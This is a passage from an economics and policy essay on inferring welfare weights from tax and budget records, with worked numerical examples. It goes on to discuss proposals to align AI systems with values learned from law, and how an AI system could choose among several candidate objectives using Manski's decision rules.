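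Even when the same method is used for every country, the results may not be comparable. Sweden provides child care, health care and education to everyone, while the United States relies more on aid for people with low incomes. A study that covers only income tax and cash benefits will miss part of what each government does for the poor. Bastani and Lundberg give this as one reason Swedish weights peak around the middle of the income distribution while some American estimates fall steadily as income rises.

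### Copies, reforms and changing values

All these comparisons treat each record as a separate decision. But institutions often copy one another, which leaves fewer independent decisions than records. If twenty towns adopt a ministry's template for their housing lists, their agreement is weak evidence that the councils independently reached the same view of who deserves a home. Each council was willing to accept the template, but some may have done so because writing their own rules was too much work.

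Copying can also create false differences. Suppose country B, with an *a* of 2, copies country A's 42.5% rate without calculating what would suit its own incomes. An analyst who assumes that B chose the best rate by its own standards, with an elasticity of 0.25, will infer a weight of 0.63 on its top earners. Because the weight in A is 0.72, B will seem to care less about the rich than A does.

Odd details, such as an income limit that is a round number only in another country's currency, can reveal copying. An institution's departures from its model are more informative, since somebody had to decide on them. The Dutch programmes have a similar problem, because every party began with the existing tax code and amended it. Their weights may be close because a tax code is hard to change, as well as because the parties agree. The parties' amendments are probably better evidence of how they differ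 than their complete schedules are.

A large reform rarely changes only one thing, so comparing the same country before and after it is less clean than it seems. Sweden's 1990–91 reform cut top tax rates and simplified the brackets shortly before a severe economic crisis. Bastani and Lundberg warn that it may also have changed how people reported their incomes, which would affect the measured *a*. Comparisons before and after the American tax reform of 1986 have the same weakness.

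Values may change too, and governments often pass reforms because values have changed. A centre-right alliance won Sweden's 2006 election on a promise to make work pay, and introduced a tax credit for workers in 2007. The new government had its own values and possibly its own beliefs. It assessed its reforms using a participation elasticity of 0.25, higher than the 0.1 that the finance ministry used two years later. An analyst who assumes that *g* stayed the same through such a change rules out one of the most likely reasons for the reform.

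The best comparisons come from events that change one factor for unrelated reasons, such as a windfall that changes a budget or a court-ordered redistricting that changes the balance of power. For beliefs, a new study could persuade a government to raise its official elasticity by 0.10 while the same ministers stay in office. If they then cut the top rate from 42.5% to 34.6%, the two equations with a known difference would apply to a single country. The analyst would still need to check that the ministers hadn't adopted the study because they already wanted the tax cut.

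### Bounds on the weights

An analyst who can't defend a single elasticity may be able to defend a range. Since 1 − g = R·e, a higher elasticity implies a lower weight, so the ends of the range give bounds on *g*. Elasticities from 0.12 to 0.40 put *g* between 0.56 and 0.87 for a top rate of 42.5%, and between 0.68 and 0.90 for country B's rate of 34.6% with *a* at 1.5.

These ranges overlap, but what they imply depends on what the countries have in common. If they share an elasticity, B's weight on top earners is higher by 0.04 to 0.13. If they share a weight instead, it must lie in both ranges, between 0.68 and 0.87. Adding the second country then narrows the bounds, even though no one knows either government's beliefs exactly. If the ranges had not overlapped, the analyst could have rejected a shared weight. If the countries share neither a weight nor an elasticity, either country could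 give its top earners more weight.

Sweden and the United States differ enough for bounds to be useful. R is about 1.11 at the American top rate of around 2010 and about 10 for Sweden since the early 1990s. Sweden's R is higher partly because of its higher top rate and partly because its top incomes thin out faster, with an *a* between 3 and 4 compared with 1.5 in the United States. Elasticities from 0.12 to 0.40 give Sweden a weight between −3 and −0.2, well below the American range. Even with the Swedish finance ministry's low figures from 2009, the weight is at most about 0.5.

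The two countries could have given top earners the same weight only if American officials expected an elasticity about nine times as high as Swedish officials did. If the Swedes expected 0.1 and the Americans 0.9, for example, neither government would have given its top earners any weight. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates never went above 0.4, so different beliefs are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Rich Americans may have more influence over tax law than rich Swedes do, which could explain much of the gap, and no range of elasticities can rule that out.

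## Institutional records as training data for AI systems

Some legal scholars and computer scientists want AI systems to learn social values from law. They see this as a partial answer to the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act in line with human aims and values. A developer who tried this would face the same ambiguity as an economist studying a tax schedule, but the developer's system might then apply the inferred values to decisions that no legislature had considered.

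### Why law appeals as a source of values

AI companies currently write most of the principles that govern how their systems behave. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, argues that democratically endorsed law would be a better source of these principles. He wants AI systems to use public law as an up-to-date record of the values that a democracy attaches to particular actions in particular situations. He concedes that law partly reflects historical political power and combines citizens' preferences imperfectly, but he still considers it the most legitimate source available, if "properly parsed". The alternatives he considers are surveys, people's judgements of ethical examples and developers' own beliefs, none of which comes from an authoritative process for combining many people's preferences.

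Legitimacy is about who may settle a disagreement, and people can have good reason to obey a law whose purpose is unclear. To learn values from such a law, a developer must also work out which of many possible objectives it served, so most of the difficulty is in making sure the law is "properly parsed".

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, also counts legitimacy among law's advantages. He argues that law should be comparatively easy for AI systems to learn, because statutes and court reports supply many worked examples and lawyers agree more often about what is legal than people do about what is ethical. As evidence of this agreement, he cites a report that American appeals courts uphold over 90% of federal district court decisions. That figure may overstate the agreement, because appeals courts often defer to the trial judge.

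Most of the law that Boeglin discusses prohibits conduct, so he turns to spending laws for what society wants to promote. An AI system might conclude from these laws that society generally values subsidies for local sports teams more than subsidies for local graffiti collectives. But each kind of explanation in the clinic example could also account for a sports subsidy. Officials may value sport more than street art, or they may have believed that the team would bring jobs. The grant rules may have excluded informal groups, or the team's owner may have threatened to move the team to another city. The spending law alone doesn't favour the first explanation over the others.

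Boeglin recognises some of these limits. He notes that a legal age limit may give courts a workable line without implying a moral difference between people just below it and people just above it. He also accepts that law is inconsistent, but thinks this makes its high-level purposes harder to understand more than it makes its rules harder to apply. He cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that lawmakers often agree on a specific result without agreeing on the principle behind it. In such cases there may be no shared objective for an AI system to learn.

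Two other proposals depend less on inferring values from past decisions. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares training a language model to writing a contract. A developer rewards some behaviour but can't specify the right reward for every situation. Contracts between people have similar gaps, which people fill with social norms, economic incentives and legal principles. The paper proposes that AI systems draw on all three. It also treats the remaining gaps as an opportunity to let the people affected help decide what a system should do.

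Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey this young field in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* and divide it into three approaches. Developers can make AI systems comply with legal rules, teach them legal methods of interpretation, or borrow legal structures such as an agent's duty of loyalty. None of these requires a system to discover what society wants overall. For example, a system can obey a speed limit without knowing how legislators weighed deaths against delays. Kolt and colleagues describe law as a "lower bound" for good behaviour, since it does not address many moral questions and covers only a small part of a community's values. This claim is more modest than Nay's and easier to defend.

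### Systems that learn from law

Law already enters AI training in several ways. Kolt and colleagues report that the training text for large models includes extensive collections of statutes and cases, and that some companies instruct their models in written specifications to obey applicable law. The original principles for Anthropic's Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. But Kolt and colleagues conclude that current systems are not generally designed to comply with the law.

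Some researchers have gone further and used law to set the reward. *Context Reasoner* (2025) trains a language model with rewards based on compliance with Europe's data protection regulation, the EU AI Act and the American medical privacy law. *LegalOne* (2026) rewards a model for reciting statutes accurately, finding every provision that applies to a set of facts, and choosing the right answer from sixteen options. One stated aim is for the model to internalise the logic of judicial decisions.

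Neither kind of reward requires a model to find the values behind the law. A model scores well on a multiple-choice question if it picks the right answer, whichever objective would explain that answer. Research on inferring a social objective from a policy is at a much earlier stage. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists such inference among the questions for future research and suggests that econometric tools might help. Pardeshi and colleagues used simulated decisions to test their method for learning an official's objective.

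### When imitation is enough

A system that only predicts or copies an institution's decisions in familiar conditions doesn't need to know their purpose. Boeglin suggests using inverse reinforcement learning on judges to find out what conduct is legal. He relies on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's controversial definition of law as a prophecy of what courts will do. Under that definition, the system needs only to forecast rulings. If two accounts of a judge's motives predict the same rulings in every case that might arise, choosing the wrong one does no harm.

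*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises a 2004 result by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which shows how a machine can imitate behaviour without learning the objective behind it. Suppose a council cares about two things, the number of years its clinic is open and the number of repairs it pays for, and gives each a fixed weight. A machine that produces the same discounted totals of both will do exactly as well as the council by the council's own standards. This is true whatever the weights are, so the machine doesn't need to learn them.

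Developers already rely on a harmless ambiguity when they train chatbots. People compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard model that Stanczak and colleagues describe, the probability that people prefer answer 1 is:

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Scores of 5 and 3 imply that people prefer the first answer 88% of the time, and so do scores of 105 and 103. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't matter if the system only chooses between answers to one question. It would matter if someone used the scores to decide which of two people asking different questions to help first, because the comparisons don't determine how scores for different questions relate.

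Some new conditions are harmless too. The American top tax rate of 42.5% fits both a believed elasticity (*e*) of 0.25 with a weight on top earners (*g*) of 0.72, and an elasticity of 0.90 with a weight of zero. If only the distribution of top incomes changed, both pairs would still give the same new rate, because the ratio (1 − g)/e can already be calculated from the old rate.

### When advice depends on the objective

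The two pairs lead to different recommendations once beliefs change. Suppose new research convinces everyone that the elasticity is 0.25. A system that had learned the first pair would still recommend 42.5%, because it already assumed an elasticity of 0.25. A system that had learned the second pair would sharply lower its estimate of how much top earners respond. With *g* at zero and *a* at 1.5, the top-rate formula would then give 1/(1 + 1.5 × 0.25), or about 73%.

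| What the system learned from the 42.5% rate | Its advice once *e* is 0.25 |
|---|---|
| *e* = 0.10, *g* = 0.89 | 23% |
| *e* = 0.25, *g* = 0.72 | 42.5% |
| *e* = 0.50, *g* = 0.45 | 59% |
| *e* = 0.90, *g* = 0 | 73% |

Before the research appeared, no test against past tax rates could have distinguished these systems. The danger is greatest when an AI system has better information than the officials it learned from, because correcting their factual mistakes is one of the main reasons to consult it. To correct a mistake, the system must distinguish the beliefs behind the old decision from the values. It will preserve the mistake if it treats a belief as a value, and it may "correct" something people wanted if it treats a value as a belief.

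If sincere, legislators' stated reasons can help to separate the two. The system could also ask. An adviser that showed a finance minister all four rates, and the weight given to each, would be more useful than one that confidently recommended 73%.

### Whether to remove the effects of power

If a developer could separate how much an institution valued each group from how much influence each group had, the developer would have to decide whether an AI system should learn from the original record or from a version with unequal influence removed.

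One side would leave the effects of power in the record, because compromises reached through a fair procedure have authority. People disagree about values, and a society needs a way to decide that the losers can accept. Boeglin describes politics as the process in which supporters of different ethical views fight over which values will bind everyone. Kolt and colleagues add that the public can take part in lawmaking and that many officials must give reasons for their decisions, whereas AI companies usually choose their principles with little public input. To remove the effects of power, unelected engineers would have to guess what people would have decided with equal influence. The resulting values would also depend heavily on the engineers' assumptions, because power and welfare weights are multiplied together in the record.

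The other side answers that leaving the effects of influence in the records is also an engineer's choice. A company that trains a system on unedited subsidy decisions has decided to treat successful lobbying as evidence of social value. Boeglin acknowledges the wider criticism that law is unrepresentative even in democracies and helps to preserve an unequal distribution of power. A system trained on law could perpetuate past exclusion.

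For example, suppose people in the south of a town gained the vote five years ago. For the previous 45 years, the council gave the north 80% of its budget, and since then it has given it 50%. A system that learned equally from all fifty budgets would give the north about 77%, because most of those budgets were set before southerners could vote.

Boeglin replies that people who object to the law's flaws should reform it for everyone, and he sees no clear reason for AI systems to follow different rules from humans. That is a good reply to someone who wants AI systems to disregard current law, but it doesn't solve the town's problem, because the town has already reformed its elections and the old budgets are still in the training data. Kolt and colleagues say that amending a law automatically updates the target, though developers must still update the legal material that their systems use. A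 system that looks up the current rules will benefit from the reform, but one trained on the archive may not.

Defenders of the record can accept this example, since a council that denied southerners the vote wasn't following a fair procedure. Boeglin limits his claim about legitimacy to democratic countries, and worries about AI systems adopting the values of governments that embrace discrimination. The harder cases involve unequal influence under rules that most people accept. For example, farmers may get more than townspeople because more of them are swing voters, or because they organise better.

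People can have good reason to accept a decision without accepting the weights it implies. If the farmers won a fair vote on the budget, townspeople have good reason to accept it, but they haven't agreed that a farmer's health should count for more when an AI system allocates hospital beds. The argument from fair procedure is strong when a system applies a law, and much weaker when the system uses weights inferred from one law to settle a question that nobody has voted on.

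Judges also regularly extend old decisions to new cases by analogy, but they publish their reasons, the losing side can often appeal, and a legislature can usually change the rule afterwards. An AI system that uses inferred weights would need similar safeguards before its decisions could have the same authority. Its developers would also have to leave room for challenges to the law itself. Kolt and colleagues point out that breaking the law is sometimes morally desirable, as in some acts of civil disobedience, and warn that AI systems that never resisted the law could create new problems.

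### Acting on several possible objectives

A developer who can't narrow the identified set to one objective doesn't have to pick the simplest candidate. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) objects to favoring simpler theories in policy research. He knows of no serious reason to believe that they are more likely to be true, and he points out that a decision-maker can ask how each option would turn out under every candidate theory, without accepting one and rejecting the rest.

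Manski writes about uncertain facts, with society supplying the objective and researchers listing the possible states of the world. The same rules can be applied to uncertain objectives, but each candidate objective then has its own scale, so there is no longer a single objective for scoring every outcome.

The first step avoids this complication because it requires only that each candidate rank the options. If one option is at least as good as another under every candidate, and better under at least one, the decision-maker can drop the worse option. In the tax example, suppose everyone accepts an elasticity of 0.25 and the only candidates for *g* are 0.72 and zero. Under both candidates, every rate below 42.5% is then worse than 42.5%, and every rate above 73% is worse than 73%.

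To choose among the remaining options, Manski describes three main rules. Let w(c, s) be the score of option *c* under candidate *s*.

- Averaging gives each candidate a probability, π(s), and picks the option with the highest Σ π(s) · w(c, s).
- Maximin looks at each option's lowest score under any candidate, and picks the option for which this is highest.
- Minimax regret looks at how far each option falls short of the best available score under each candidate. This shortfall is the option's regret. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

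Suppose a system must choose between three options, A, B and C. Under one objective, A scores 10, B scores 7 and C scores 0. Under the other, A scores 0, B scores 7 and C scores 10.

| Option | Average, if both objectives are equally likely | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 10 |

All three rules pick B, the compromise. Averaging would pick A if the first objective were more than 70% likely, and C if it were less than 30% likely. The record can't supply these probabilities, because seeing it gives no reason to shift belief between two objectives that predict it equally well. Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities.

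The rules also depend on how the objectives are scaled. If there is only one objective, multiplying every score by ten or adding 20 to each leaves the ranking, and so the choice, the same. But when there are two objectives, making either change to just one of them can alter the choice.

| Change to the second objective | Averaging, equal probabilities | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
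| None | B | B | B |
| Multiply its scores by 10 | C | B | C |
| Add 20 to its scores | B | A | B |

Averaging and minimax regret require that a one-point gain mean the same under both objectives. Maximin requires that a given score represent the same level of success under both. An institution's choices can't show whether either condition holds, because rescaling its objective would leave those choices unchanged.

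A developer might try to solve this by setting every objective's best available score to 10 and its worst to 0, but this assumes that the two objectives have equal stakes, which may be false. It also makes the choice depend on irrelevant options. Suppose someone adds a terrible option, D, which scores 0 under the first objective and −90 under the second. After rescaling, the second objective gives A a score of 9, B 9.7 and C 10. All three rules now pick A instead of B, although nobody would choose D.

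A system that can divide its resources may not have to commit to one option. Manski shows that when it is unclear which of two treatments is better, the minimax-regret choice is often to split people between them. If B were unavailable and scores were proportional to the resources each option received, an even split between A and C would score 5 under each objective. The largest regret would be 5, compared with 10 for choosing either option alone.

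In the tax example, both candidates measure top earners' dollars against a dollar of public money, so it is at least reasonable to treat their scales as comparable. Averaging them with equal probabilities gives a weight of 0.36 and a top rate of about 63%. Minimax regret gives about 61%, if the elasticity stays at 0.25 and *a* at 1.5 across such large changes. Under either candidate, a 61% rate does worse than the best rate by about $18,000 per top taxpayer. The shortfall could be about $100,000 at a 42.5% rate and about $55,000 at 73%.

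Maximin is more sensitive to the baseline the system uses to measure benefits. If the system compares each rate with no tax on the bracket, maximin picks 42.5%, because a given tax always scores lower under the candidate objective that gives weight to top earners. If the system measures gains and losses from the present rate, maximin keeps any present rate between 42.5% and 73%, because every change scores as a loss under one of the candidate objectives. A cautious rule like maximin can therefore protect whatever policy is already in force.

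Manski says that when several options survive the first step, these rules can make a choice reasonable but not optimal. They also cannot protect against a possibility missing from the list. For example, if the developer had left out the objective with a weight of 0.89 on top earners, the system would dismiss every rate below 42.5%, even though the best rate under that objective is 23%.
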